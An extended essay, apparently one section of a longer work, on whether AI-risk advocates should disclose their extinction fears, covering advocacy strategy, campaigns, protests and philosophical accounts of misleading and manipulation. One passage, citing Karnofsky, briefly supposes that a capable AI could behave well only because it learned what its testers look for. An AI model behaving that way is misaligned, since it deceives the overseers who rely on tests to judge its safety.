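Leahy and Alfour assumed that the people they accused agreed with them. But they treated several beliefs as one: that the risk of extinction exceeds 10% unless AGI progress stops, that a saner world would have stopped it already, and that people should campaign for a stop now. Someone can believe that a saner world would have stopped and still disagree that people should campaign for a stop now.

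They singled out Paul Christiano, whose silence they called the loudest. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He had often said the risk would be lower if developers could agree to build AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so it would probably require clearer evidence of danger. Another reader thought well-designed rules short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%, and that many of the accused agreed. A third reader would happily have pressed a button that stopped AGI for fifty years, but considered a general pause bad policy for real governments. He thought climate scientists had helped their cause by warning about climate change, and that pressing them to endorse an end to economic growth had hurt it.

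The same disagreement came up two years later in the comments on Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). One participant, speaking for people who put the risk at about 25%, said he could not honestly tell the world that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because in many possible futures a campaign to stop it would make things worse. He compared such campaigners to the Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime and had a point about it, but had not thought enough about what might replace it.

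So a moderate proposal is poor evidence of a hidden belief. Still, another participant described a group whom the accusation does seem to fit. These people would stop AI development if they could be sure of stopping it well, and they find the present situation unacceptable by any normal standard. Yet they tell outsiders that stopping is naive and that continuing with safeguards is sensible. Their doubts about a pause are sincere, but outsiders never learn how alarmed they are.

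People who work with governments have a different excuse. OliviaJ, who spent about half a year at Conjecture, used to make much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but became more sympathetic to the other side after moving to Washington. She explained why in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation with habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong. It takes many steps to connect an AI takeover to the policy an official is considering, so she was tempted to mention extinction briefly and move on to something more closely related to the policy that was also true, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. She had also heard secondhand that someone's congressional office took them less seriously after they brought up extinction.

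Blunt speakers can also make life harder for other advocates. Several people in Washington worried about enthusiastic newcomers who secure a meeting, get basic facts about Congress wrong and leave the staff unimpressed. When a more experienced group brings a similar proposal six months later, the staff already associate it with amateurs. Leahy and Alfour complain that quiet colleagues make it harder to speak candidly, but those colleagues could complain that clumsy candour gets in the way of all other advocacy. Nobody in the dispute had more than anecdotes to show which problem is worse.

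OliviaJ thought it was probably fine to leave extinction out of a meeting because there was too much to explain. But she disliked it when someone who thought catastrophe overwhelmingly likely spoke of "some chance" of it, or asked everyone to avoid the press. She was also bothered by what she called a missing mood. Policy staff would say that AI had immense potential and immense risks, and that government should balance innovation with safety. She wouldn't call this lying, but listeners wouldn't guess that the speaker thought everyone might die.

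habryka's sympathy ran out when people asked their friends to conceal what they believed or whom they knew. He also cited Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND. At a Senate hearing in 2023, a senator who had mentioned catastrophic predictions about AGI asked how great the risk was and how soon it might matter. Matheny answered that he didn't know, and turned to audits and controls on computing power. habryka thought this deliberately evasive. That is a hard thing to establish, since an expert may truly not know. But a direct question does take away the excuse that there was too much to explain, because the listener has raised the subject. If the parent asks Nora whether chatbots are what worries her most, she can't go on talking about chatbots.

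Most of this evidence comes from 2023, and speaking out has probably become less risky since. Leahy and Alfour had imagined safety staff inside AI companies saying publicly that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. Hubinger of Anthropic said nearly that in September 2026. An official may still find the idea far-fetched, but an adviser can no longer use the excuse that nobody respectable talks this way.

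Critics also said that the people making these accusations played politics. The year before the post on lying, Alfour had asked LessWrong to delete some comments that criticised OpenAI, a request he and habryka later discussed publicly (habryka and Alfour, in *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*). habryka recalled Conjecture saying that the comments would antagonise people at AI companies and disrupt its own attempts to influence them from the inside. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different story from Conjecture, but she too thought the company did whatever was tactically useful at the time. A member of ControlAI's early campaign, whose leader then also worked at Conjecture, had a more favourable view. This member had joined with such warnings in mind, but was impressed by how often colleagues asked whether they believed what they were publishing.

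Alfour can be inconsistent and still be right, but his inconsistency makes the word "cowardice" harder to defend. He evidently once thought that a good relationship with an AI company was worth some silence, and he asked others to stay silent too. He is unlikely to have done so out of fear.

### Four practical reasons

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give four reasons for raising the subject directly. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. They say they are "nerds to our bones" and claim no expertise in politics.

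Their first reason is that people notice dishonesty, mostly through the bad arguments it produces. If Nora considers deepfakes a secondary problem, her reasons for thinking so will show up as gaps in her argument when she presents deepfakes as an emergency. A listener who spots the gaps will decide that she is either confused or hiding something, and won't want her as an ally either way.

The point about gaps is good, and more convincing than a general claim that people can sense insincerity. In most experiments, people do little better than chance at telling lies from truth by a speaker's manner. But the point applies only to advocates who exaggerate a harm or don't much care about it. McCoy, who organises on the left around jobs and surveillance, would have no gaps to hide, and neither would Nora if she told the parent that chatbots are a moderate problem with some simple remedies.

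Yudkowsky and Soares also think advocates don't need to avoid the subject of extinction. Soares has been at dinners where AI-safety advocates cautiously raised the danger of terrorists using AI, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of superintelligence wiping everyone out. Such stories, and the warm endorsements their book received from former security officials, are evidence about what moves people, but they come from a small and unusual audience. If most people stopped listening when they heard the word "extinction", this reason would fail, but the other three would not be affected.

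Another reason is that measures against other harms won't stop superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there "isn't zero overlap", and think advocates can win some support by pointing it out, but they doubt that governments will stumble on an adequate response to a problem they aren't trying to solve. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, and a law on deepfakes or companion chatbots is unlikely to grow into that. Such a law might well lead to the testing that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for, though. Nora can therefore reasonably start from everyday harms if she thinks testing would provide most of the protection needed, but not if she thinks only a halt would be enough.

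The remaining reason is lack of time. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that there are years to spare for moving people gradually from familiar worries to superintelligence. Soares seems to act on this belief, as Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left and that he has stopped saving for retirement.

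Urgency can also favour starting with a more familiar concern. An advocate who expects disaster by 2030 might want the largest coalition she can assemble by 2028, and far more people already care about jobs than about superintelligence. The argument from urgency depends, too, on how long it takes to lead an audience from the familiar concern to the full one. It counts against a plan to win a child-safety law now and broaden it over a decade, but it has little force against Brinkman's proposed job-loss course, which would get from automation to extinction in half an hour.

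### Courage and the Californian bill

Soares had been giving colleagues similar advice for years, and in *A case for courage* he tried to show exactly what he wanted from them with sample sentences. One statement he considers courageous is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." Another is an AI developer's admission that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and that all the companies should ideally be shut down, but that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares considers this admission courageous even though he concedes that the developer's conduct may be a bit cowardly.

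His cowardly examples sound much more reasonable. One is that everybody can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make biological weapons. Another is that the danger deserves attention even if the chance of it is very small. Each is cowardly only when the speaker privately thinks something stronger. A biosecurity expert who has no view on superintelligence could make the bioweapons statement candidly. But Nora, who puts the chance at 30%, would be cowardly to talk about small chances, and doing so could also cause harm. One reader of sceptical blogs reported a widespread belief that AI-safety advocates rely on tiny probabilities of enormous disasters, and said people resent this as a trick.

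Courage in this sense depends on what a speaker says, not how fiercely she says it. Soares gives the example of someone who tells a senator that he needn't agree, states her own belief plainly, offers to explain it whenever he likes, and suggests they work together in the meantime where their interests overlap. She has joined a coalition without concealing anything. Soares's test is whether the speaker has "straightforwardly named the key issue", which doesn't require frightening the audience as much as possible.

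Soares had also advised people to share their concerns as if they were obvious and sensible. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, thought this was a mistake when the audience doesn't find them obvious, because people who hear a contested claim delivered as common sense wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots and don't feel free to disagree. He prefers to state his concerns plainly and say which parts he expects people to doubt. He tells them, for instance, that it is easier to believe AI will be a huge deal than that it might want to take our stuff. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend, and said his point was narrower. Specialists who have spent years arguing over whether the risk is 25% or 90% often sound hesitant to outsiders, even though they all think the situation is reckless.

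They disagreed more sharply over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares describes it as more or less a duty to file annual safety reports, but developers would also have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut their models down. The bill referred to mass casualties and to damage of at least $500 million, but did not mention extinction. Soares had urged friends who were drafting it to say outright that AI threatened everyone's lives and to write rules to match. One of these friends took the veto as proof that the advice was wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law.

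Soares drew the opposite lesson. He pointed to Ted Cruz, who warned that regulation would hold America back in its race with China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Both treated AI as an ordinary industry, which suggested to Soares that they had not understood what the bill's supporters feared. He thought this misunderstanding was natural, because people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

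Soares admits that both sides could fit the veto to what they already believed, so it didn't settle their disagreement. Newsom signed the milder SB 53 the following year, which supports the friend, though only on what can pass. But Soares cared less about passing the bill than the friend did. He recalls saying at the time, though he allows for hindsight, that an explicit bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation. He thinks politicians learned from SB 1047 that extinction was unmentionable and that paperwork could deal with the problem.

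Shlegeris couldn't see whose vote or signature a bill stronger than SB 1047 would have won, and he thought it certainly wouldn't have won over the companies and investors who had lobbied against SB 1047. He thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. He also attributed Washington's growing interest mostly to improvements in AI. Soares replied that he had found congressional staff receptive as early as the summer of 2023, and that people who spoke bluntly had helped to increase that interest. Even the friend who helped draft the bill, who was surprised by the book's endorsements, said only that courage was working in 2025, which doesn't show that it would have worked two years earlier.

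### Predicting what the public will accept

In 2026 some supporters of candour added the argument that effective altruists' careful manoeuvres around the Overton window depend on predictions nobody can make. This objection would apply even if nobody minded being misled. It grew out of a complaint by Rob Bensinger, who thought the manoeuvres had plausibly worked out worse than the ordinary alarm people feel about any frightening technology.

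If Nora tells the legislator that she is worried about bioweapons, she can make a fair guess at how he will react. If her aim is to make superintelligence easier to discuss in two years, she also has to predict how journalists will report the remark, what her opponents will infer about her, how her allies will change their own messages, and how all of these people will react to one another. Many of them will also be trying to change which views are acceptable to discuss. An unexpected event can then make the plan irrelevant. For years, AI safety advocates spoke in public about technical problems and nearer harms while they built credibility. Then ChatGPT made AI a public issue almost overnight, and people outside the movement began talking about extinction without any of the preparation that advocates had thought necessary.

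People who tailor their message to an audience rarely discover that they were wrong to do so, because people remember successful campaigns and forget messages that made no difference. A speaker can always say the time isn't right yet, so one who holds back out of fear can keep believing she is being prudent.

"Defund the Police" is the main example. Some of the American activists who used the slogan in 2020 hoped that an extreme demand would make smaller reforms, such as moving part of a police budget to social services, look moderate. Instead, Republicans attached the slogan to Democrats who had never supported it, and the moderate reforms lost support by association. Polls found the slogan unpopular even with many Black voters who liked the policies behind it.

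The example is an odd one to use in favour of candour, because other activists meant the slogan literally and fared no better than the strategists who used it as an overstatement. Opponents could twist either message, and they can do the same to "everyone dies". Candid speakers also rely on predictions about how people will react. Soares expects courage to persuade officials, just as others hope caution will. At most, Nora's ignorance removes one excuse for hiding her view, but it doesn't show that revealing it will help.

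Supporters of the argument concede that years of patient credibility-building probably did some good, and that the story in which caution backfired is the kind of after-the-fact explanation they distrust. They also concede that gradual strategies have worked, notably in legal campaigns that bring cases in a deliberate order. The strategies that worked tend to have a well-defined audience, a short chain of causes, an institution behind them and quick feedback when something goes wrong. Brinkman's course could have most of these advantages, since an organisation could count within weeks how many people who came about their jobs had signed up to learn about extinction. The argument is much stronger against the adviser who has been waiting since 2019 for the right moment.

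### Candour as an organisation's policy

MIRI's 2024 communications strategy turned these ideas into a policy. MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and it expected ordinary political bargaining to water down any weaker demand until it was useless. It said it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window instead of shifting it. It planned basic material for policymakers, their advisers and the public, and continued discussion with technical experts, who could hold its arguments to a high standard. MIRI therefore intended to vary the level of detail by audience but give every audience the same conclusion.

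MIRI also planned a route for newcomers that resembles a funnel. Someone might hear about MIRI on a talk show, look up its website or read its book, and then follow it on social media. MIRI calls the short-lived material "wave" content and the lasting material "rock" content. Unlike in Brinkman's second route, newcomers learn about the danger of extinction at the start.

MIRI defended its bluntness by saying that audiences know when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message could motivate such drastic measures. It also observed that many other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, which left a need for candid ones. PauseAI, which organises protests for a halt to advanced AI development, makes a similar argument. Its *Communication Strategy* forbids "tactical self-censorship" because if every organisation hid how worried it was, nobody would be left to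 tell the truth.

These are good reasons for somebody to be candid, but they are weaker reasons for Nora, who could keep quiet and let PauseAI speak. To show that she must speak too, a supporter of candour has to return to what she owes the parent, or to Leahy and Alfour's complaint that quiet colleagues make candid ones look like cranks.

PauseAI's rule, which was still on its website in November 2025, allows plenty of discussion of familiar harms. The same document encourages members to say that job loss, deepfakes and surveillance will get worse, and lists unions among the audiences to approach because their members' jobs are in danger. In the discussion of Soares's essay, a campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI described how this worked at a protest against Google DeepMind, which the group accused of breaking safety promises made at a summit in Seoul. The promises were topical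 and easy to check, and the signs, the speeches and even the comic sketch all gave extinction as a major reason to care about them. Under PauseAI's rule, Nora could keep most of her union talk, but she would have to add what she left out.

MIRI has kept its message and changed some of its methods. It still describes its work as an effort to prevent human extinction, and its updates in autumn 2026 announced that the global conversation on AI had begun. At the end of 2025, it expected to produce less new material and give more help to people raising the alarm with their own audiences (MIRI, 2025). In November 2026, it launched a public campaign that included outdoor advertising in New York and a film intended for cinemas.

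The campaign's film openly presents superintelligence as a threat to everything people love. But rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that neither the film nor the website explains what superintelligence is, and that the film gives no reason to think it would kill anyone. Viewers are left with the thought that extinction would be bad, which they already knew. Another forum user answered that plenty of people distrust AI companies and have heard the idea before. That may be true, but viewers who haven't heard it learn what MIRI believes without learning why, and have to take it on trust. In 2024 MIRI wanted writers who could restrict themselves to valid arguments, a standard the film meets only because it makes no argument.

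## The case for changing the presentation but disclosing the belief

On a third view, Nora can spend nearly the whole evening with the parent on phone settings, in whatever words and examples suit the parent, as long as the parent can learn what she believes and why she is there. She can't use any plan that depends on the audience not knowing her own concern. She might say, "My own biggest worry is that a much more powerful AI could kill us all. That isn't tonight's subject, but I'm happy to talk about it afterwards." Soares's model speaker does much the same with the senator.

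### What a reasonable listener would infer

A critic of several well-known writers has proposed that writers ask what a reasonable reader would come away believing, both about the world and about the writer's own views. By this standard, writers mislead readers if they can foresee that readers will get either one wrong. Unlike Leahy and Alfour, the critic doesn't call this lying, and even gave up the phrase "lie by omission".

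One of the critic's examples is Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who has advised the Trump administration. Ball used to defend open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, mostly by arguing that it spreads the technology and helps innovation. He later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had entered the field partly because he feared AI companies would gain too much power over everyone else. He believed the arguments about innovation too, and chose them because they would make sense to people at the time. But his readers couldn't evaluate his concern about power because he hadn't told them about it.

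Some readers of the criticism defended Ball. One called political lobbying the obvious situation in which to stress what the audience cares about, and another thought that people can offer some reasons for a policy without having to reveal which reasons matter most to them. That is fair when listeners know they are hearing a lobbyist, but less convincing for an independent writer, whose readers want to know what he thinks, or for Nora when a union invites her as an expert.

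The journalist Kelsey Piper held back how worried she was. By the critic's account, she was making serious preparations for a pandemic in early 2020 while her articles stressed uncertainty and discouraged panic. She later said she deeply regretted not telling her readers sooner what she had told her family. Piper's case is closer to Nora's position with the legislator, since Nora mainly leaves out her 30%.

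But Covid also shows what can go wrong when influential people share their hunches. One commenter recalled public intellectuals who confidently predicted that warm weather would end the pandemic, or who trusted ivermectin to protect them, and said that people who listened to them had died. Piper's hunch happened to be right. The critic suggests labelling each claim. Piper could have reported the official advice, then added that she was more worried, for reasons she couldn't fully justify. The critic guessed that such labels would make an article about 2% longer.

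Labels won't stop devoted followers from copying a writer's guess, but they give everyone else a reason for caution. Another commenter suggested that the duty to disclose a belief depends on the speaker's confidence multiplied by the belief's importance. Nora's estimate is shaky but matters enormously, so she should disclose it, explain that it is shaky, and mention that the typical AI researcher gives a much lower figure.

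Ball said he would bet his own money on forecasts that he wouldn't use in policy advice, because advice that affects many people requires more confidence. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared this to a doctor who recommends one thing to a patient but would do another in the patient's place. Ball's higher bar for policy is reasonable, but a doctor can give both answers, and most patients would want to hear them.

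### The version that is easiest to accept

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wants audiences to hear more than the most agreeable version of the message because understanding only part of it can lead them to favor a race to build AI. Suppose Nora wants to convince a friend that AI will be very powerful and that building it carelessly is dangerous. She starts with its power, because the danger makes no sense without it. The friend accepts that part, doesn't quite follow the rest, and decides that the right country or company had better build it first. Karnofsky says he has seen several significant instances of this, and he worries about it most with people in national security.

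He is also wary of warnings that stress only the dangers people find easy to understand. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous because chatbots give teenagers bad advice may relax once the chatbots behave. But a more capable system might behave well only because it has learned what its testers look for, and that person would take its good behaviour as proof of safety. He therefore thinks listeners should understand enough to hold their own in a detailed argument, a standard he recommends mainly to people whose audience hears from them often. Nora can't teach the parent that much in an evening about phone settings, but she can avoid leaving the parent with the idea that better settings would solve the problem.

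A more general rule, "Bayesian honesty", came out of the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay *Meta-Honesty*. It forbids giving people information that you expect to move their beliefs in the wrong direction. One forum user applied it to a proposal to introduce people to AI risk through recommender systems, the software that chooses what appears in a social media feed. Listeners might conclude that effective altruists were mainly worried about political polarisation, when many were extremely frightened of something else.

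The effect is easy to calculate with invented numbers. Let E mean that extinction is Nora's main worry, and C that she talks only about chatbots. By Bayes' rule, the parent should then believe E with probability

P(E | C) = P(C | E) P(E) / [P(C | E) P(E) + P(C | not E) P(not E)]

Suppose the parent starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Nora fears extinction. The parent assumes that someone who feared extinction would leave it out only 10% of the time, while someone with other worries would leave it out 95% of the time. After an hour of true statements that leave it out, the parent's estimate falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.76), or about 2.6%, even though Nora does fear extinction. Most of the drop comes from the assumption that a frightened person would speak up. If the parent thought everyone left extinction out equally often, the estimate would stay at 20%.

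Bayesian honesty can't replace the ordinary ban on lying, however, because a made-up story about a murderous robot might move the parent closer to what Nora considers the truth. The rule can also give conflicting answers about the same message. A talk about chatbots may make the parent more worried about AI, which Nora thinks is right, but more mistaken about what worries Nora. The critic's standard works better here because it applies to each belief separately.

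### A talk to national conservatives

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who has long warned about AI, spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including many Trump administration staff. He told the audience that artificial superintelligence would ruin five things they cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

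He adapted much of the talk to suit his audience. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs without ever assimilating, and warned that husbands would no longer be breadwinners. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of the Bay Area, and called superintelligence a "false god". But he put extinction first and gave his own estimate of its probability, well over 50%. He then told the audience that many people seemed oddly unconcerned about extinction, so he would spend the rest of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He ended by asking for a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development, and argued that America and China were racing off the same cliff.

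On AI, the talk did what the third view requires. The speaker spent most of it on the audience's worries, but he made his own clear at the start and explained why he was changing the subject. He also posted the full text on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom dislike this kind of politics, so they could check what he had said.

One reader there asked whether Miller really opposed atheism and transhumanism (using technology to change human nature), and said that it would be disrespectful and manipulative to pretend to share the audience's fears. Miller answered that he had considered himself an atheist for decades and was now an agnostic. He had no objection to modest genetic selection but opposed replacing humanity with machines. His answer on genetics is consistent with the text, which hardly mentions the subject. The complaint is harder to dismiss on religion, because he called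 AI developers "apostates to our faith", and a reasonable listener would have taken him for a believer. He had disclosed his belief about extinction but left a false impression about his belief in God, and that impression may have been part of why the audience trusted him.

Other readers objected to Miller's claim that people who know more about AI generally think doom more likely. One pointed out that the thousands of people building AI know a lot about it too. Miller then narrowed the claim to people who know about AI risk and safety. He had also told the conference that almost everyone in AI saw superintelligence as Russian roulette and disagreed only about whether the gun held one bullet or five. He was open about his own estimate, but his account of everyone else's was inaccurate. Even one bullet in six chambers is a 17% chance, more than three times the median estimate in the 2023 survey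 of researchers.

Some LessWrong users doubted that such an alliance would last. They had read press reports of conference speakers complaining about AI with left-wing values, and one user expected much of the anger to fade if a company produced a model that promoted conservative values. Miller replied that conservatives held power in Washington and that his critics knew little about them. The objection applies to tailored arguments generally, because people who oppose superintelligence to protect marriage or religion could accept a version that seemed to protect those things. Miller had at least told his listeners why he would still oppose such a version.

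### A march with several causes

Groups can also each cover a different subject and say openly that they disagree. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and a new group called Pull the Plug led about 300 people on a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. On its sign-up page, PauseAI had said that the groups had "different concerns and perspectives on AI". There it also demanded that the heads of AI companies support a pause in principle, and gave extinction as the reason. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) described each group's cause separately. Pull the Plug wanted to stop harms from current products, and a third group, Assemble, wanted citizens' assemblies.

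Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, had kept the two brands "clearly distinct" so that his group's message stayed on future AI. At the march, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything." An illustrator worried about her livelihood could march beside someone worried about extinction without either pretending to share the other's concern.

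In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone describes coming away uneasy. Speeches about monopolies and nuclear power, and a general hostility to big technology companies, drowned out the few references to extinction. In the discussion groups afterwards, half the people at the writer's table were mainly worried about extinction, but the summary for the room mentioned it only as the first item in a long list. The organisers had been candid, yet a passer-by could easily have missed that concern. In a coalition, each group has to state its beliefs in the speeches and on the placards as well as on the sign-up page.

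The groups marched separately that autumn. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people joined PauseAI UK's March Against AI Extinction on 21 November. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) reports that hundreds joined Pull the Plug's march on 5 December. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance and damage to the environment, but not extinction. Nothing suggests that its organisers privately fear extinction most, so they apparently had no such belief to disclose.

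### When and where to disclose

Nora has to disclose her belief before her listeners give her something they might have refused had they known it. The parent gives her little more than an evening, so she can explain the phone settings first and mention extinction before the parent goes home. The union members should hear it before they vote, and people asked to sign a petition should hear it before they sign. Brinkman's deepfake quiz would need a notice beside the email address box that the organisation will also write about AI killing everyone. Online audiences leave early, so the title or the first few seconds may be the only safe place to disclose. Ball and Piper disclosed too late for anyone who had already relied on their articles, and Ball did so on a podcast that many of his readers may never have heard.

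A link to the disclosure is usually not enough. If three viewers in a hundred follow it, the other ninety-seven leave with the same false impression as if it weren't there. The critic of Ball and Piper was content with a single sentence of disclosure, but doubted that it would count if it appeared in chapter 43 of a thousand-page book.

Messinger and Critch offer a more exact rule in *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*. They compare a person or organisation to an onion whose layers may hide what is inside but must not mislead people about it. Someone who says "I keep my health private" passes the test if they later turn out to have gout, but not if they turn out to run a cocaine business. By this test, a "Learn more" link under a video about deepfakes fails if it leads to an argument about extinction. A link that says "We think AI could kill everyone, and here is why"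 passes, even though few people will click it. One reader of the test noticed that vague statements are also risky, since a person who keeps their finances private might be rich or broke. If Nora says only that she has "bigger worries", the parent may think she means unemployment.

An "about" page is a good place for details that people go looking for, such as who runs a group. After the February march, a LessWrong user complained that Pull the Plug's website named no organisers. Its *About Us* page now introduces five team members by first name. But an "about" page can't correct an impression that the main message gives to people who never visit the page. Someone who has seen only FLI's reported advertisement about a child's suicide, for example, won't have read the warning of extinction on FLI's website.

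When there is no room even for a short explanation, the anonymous essay *Deep honesty* suggests telling people that you are simplifying or avoiding a topic. It also gives a selfish reason for openness. If Nora imagines ten possible messages and picks the one she expects to work best, she will probably pick one whose effect she has overestimated, much as the winner of an auction tends to have overvalued the prize. Listeners who know what she really thinks can correct for mistakes she hasn't noticed.

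Whether disclosure defeats the purpose of a gentle start depends on why the start works. If the parent listens because chatbots are familiar and the advice is useful, those reasons still hold after Nora mentions extinction. PauseAI UK openly describes job loss and autonomous weapons as good stepping stones towards talking about extinction, and relies on its name to remind people what it wants. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September 2026, after prominent warnings of extinction and news of rogue AI agents. Open talk of extinction evidently doesn't put everyone off, though we can't tell from sign-ups how many people it did.

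If a gentle start works only because the audience doesn't know what the speaker believes, it will stop working once she tells them. The legislator might take Nora's advice on the testing bill less seriously after hearing her 30% estimate, and he might be wrong to. But he would be using her belief to judge how far to trust her, and if she hid it, she would be doing so because she knew he would find it relevant.

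## When omission deceives and when leading people on manipulates

Philosophers usually discuss hidden beliefs using smaller cases than Nora's. A dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son in good health yesterday but knows that he died soon afterwards. "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true but leave her with the same false belief. If she hadn't asked, the doctor could have withheld the news by talking only about her medication. Whether that deceived her would depend on what she took the silence about her son to mean.

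### Lying, misleading and withholding

In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) defines a lie as something false that a person knowingly says in order to deceive. A deliberately misleading statement is true but meant to produce a false belief. Leahy and Alfour's definition of lying covers both. By Saul's definitions, Nora hasn't lied to the parent, and she has deliberately misled the parent only if she wanted the parent to think chatbots are her main worry. If she merely foresaw that impression and didn't correct it, she has misled the parent, but not deliberately.

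Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, rejects the common view that someone who has to deceive should at least avoid lying. Outside a few special contexts, such as giving evidence in court, she thinks that a person who feels the need to deceive "might as well just go ahead and lie". As Webber (2023) summarises her reasons, liars and misleaders can have the same intention and get the same result, and both use the ordinary rules of conversation. Clea Rees considers misleading generally worse. Listeners have to trust both what a speaker states and what the speaker implies, and a misleader abuses both kinds of trust, while a liar abuses only the first. Webber still considers lying the more serious wrong, partly because people need to be able to rely on plain statements even from speakers whose hints they distrust.

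Another argument for judging misleaders less harshly is that their victims share the blame, since they drew the false conclusion themselves. John (2018), in *Scientific deceit*, replies that this assumes the speaker and listener know about the same amount. Laypeople, like the parent listening to Nora, usually can't spot the gap between what an expert said and what she implied.

Nobody in this dispute thinks misleading people is harmless, so Nora can't defend herself by pointing out that every sentence was true. She could still say that people leave things out all the time. John answers that a scientist's silence deceives when listeners expect her to speak up and so will take her silence as evidence. A senior epidemiologist who stays out of a public argument about a vaccine, knowing that people will conclude it is safe, deceives them if its safety isn't established, but an obscure researcher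 who leaves a dull result unpublished deceives nobody. Nora is closer to the epidemiologist if the school introduced her as an expert on AI risk, and closer to the obscure researcher if it introduced her as someone who knows about phones.

John also describes deceptions that take several statements. His epidemiologist says on Monday that one study found no side effects, on Tuesday that another found none, and on Wednesday that nobody knows of a mechanism that would cause any. Each statement is true, but she leaves out the animal studies that did find side effects. John counts this as a kind of "wishful speaking", which means making a claim the evidence doesn't establish because it would be good if people believed it. He thinks it is just as bad if she arranges for three colleagues to make one statement each. That complicates the idea that four different people could have Nora's four conversations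 and all be candid. Each of them could be candid, but whoever chose and paid them would still have deceived the public if the series was meant to make people infer something the evidence doesn't support.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a more sympathetic omission. Anna is arguing with Bob about abortion and leaves out facts about foetal development because she thinks he would wrongly take them as a reason to reject her view. Breakey thinks she manipulates Bob, even though she gives only good arguments for things she believes, because Bob would want to weigh those facts for himself. Breakey excuses her if time is short and she uses it for the points she considers strongest, or if Bob has good reason to expect one-sidedness, as people do from lawyers, politicians and salespeople. Putting the facts in the small print doesn't excuse her if she does so to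 hide them.

So it matters whether the legislator thinks Nora is a lobbyist. If he does, he knows to ask what she has left out, but the parent has no such warning. Breakey's argument also applies to some very candid people. A campaigner who announces her own 30% estimate but leaves out the researcher survey's 5% median because it would make the audience complacent has treated her listeners as Anna treated Bob.

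Speakers can also owe people information for reasons unrelated to deception. Suppose a surveyor inspecting a roof smells gas in the kitchen. The client wouldn't infer anything about the kitchen from a report on the roof, but the surveyor obviously has to speak, because the danger is serious, mentioning it takes no effort, and the client can act on it. Nora believes in a far greater danger, but she is much less certain of it, and the parent can do less about it than the client can about a gas leak. Still, the parent can vote and sign petitions, which seems enough to give Nora some duty to mention the danger, though perhaps not to spend the evening on it.

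### Three accounts of manipulation

A speaker who discloses everything can still manipulate, for instance by nagging. Philosophers have tried to say what nagging, flattery, guilt trips and frightening advertisements have in common, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) finds problems with every answer.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too narrow. Subliminal advertising would fit the definition if it worked as people imagine, but hardly anything else does. A politician with no religious beliefs might quote scripture so that devout voters will think he is one of them. He would surely be manipulating them, but he needs them to infer from the quotation that he shares their values and to treat this as grounds for voting for him. Miller invited the same inferences with the phrase "apostates to our faith". Philosophers could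 widen the definition to cover any influence that isn't an argument, but then it would also cover graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a suit to a job interview.

Robert Noggle thinks manipulation is an attempt to give someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or attention fixed on something that hardly matters to the decision. Iago does all of this to Othello. A child who nags for an ice cream is a hard case for this account, because the parent who gives in has no false beliefs and may feel exactly as irritated as the situation deserves. Noggle has since answered that such pressure makes people act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. His account also leaves open who decides whether a mental state is faulty. Some of its supporters say the manipulator has to think it is, and others say it has to be faulty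 in fact. Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that the first version is awkward for campaigns, because dozens of people may work on one advertisement and disagree about how frightened the public ought to be.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. That fits much of what happens online, but not the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion and a voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater would start a war. Viewers could see that it was meant to scare them away from Goldwater, yet it remains a standard example of political manipulation. Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. This fits a funnel better, but the intention behind "Daisy"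 was hardly hidden either.

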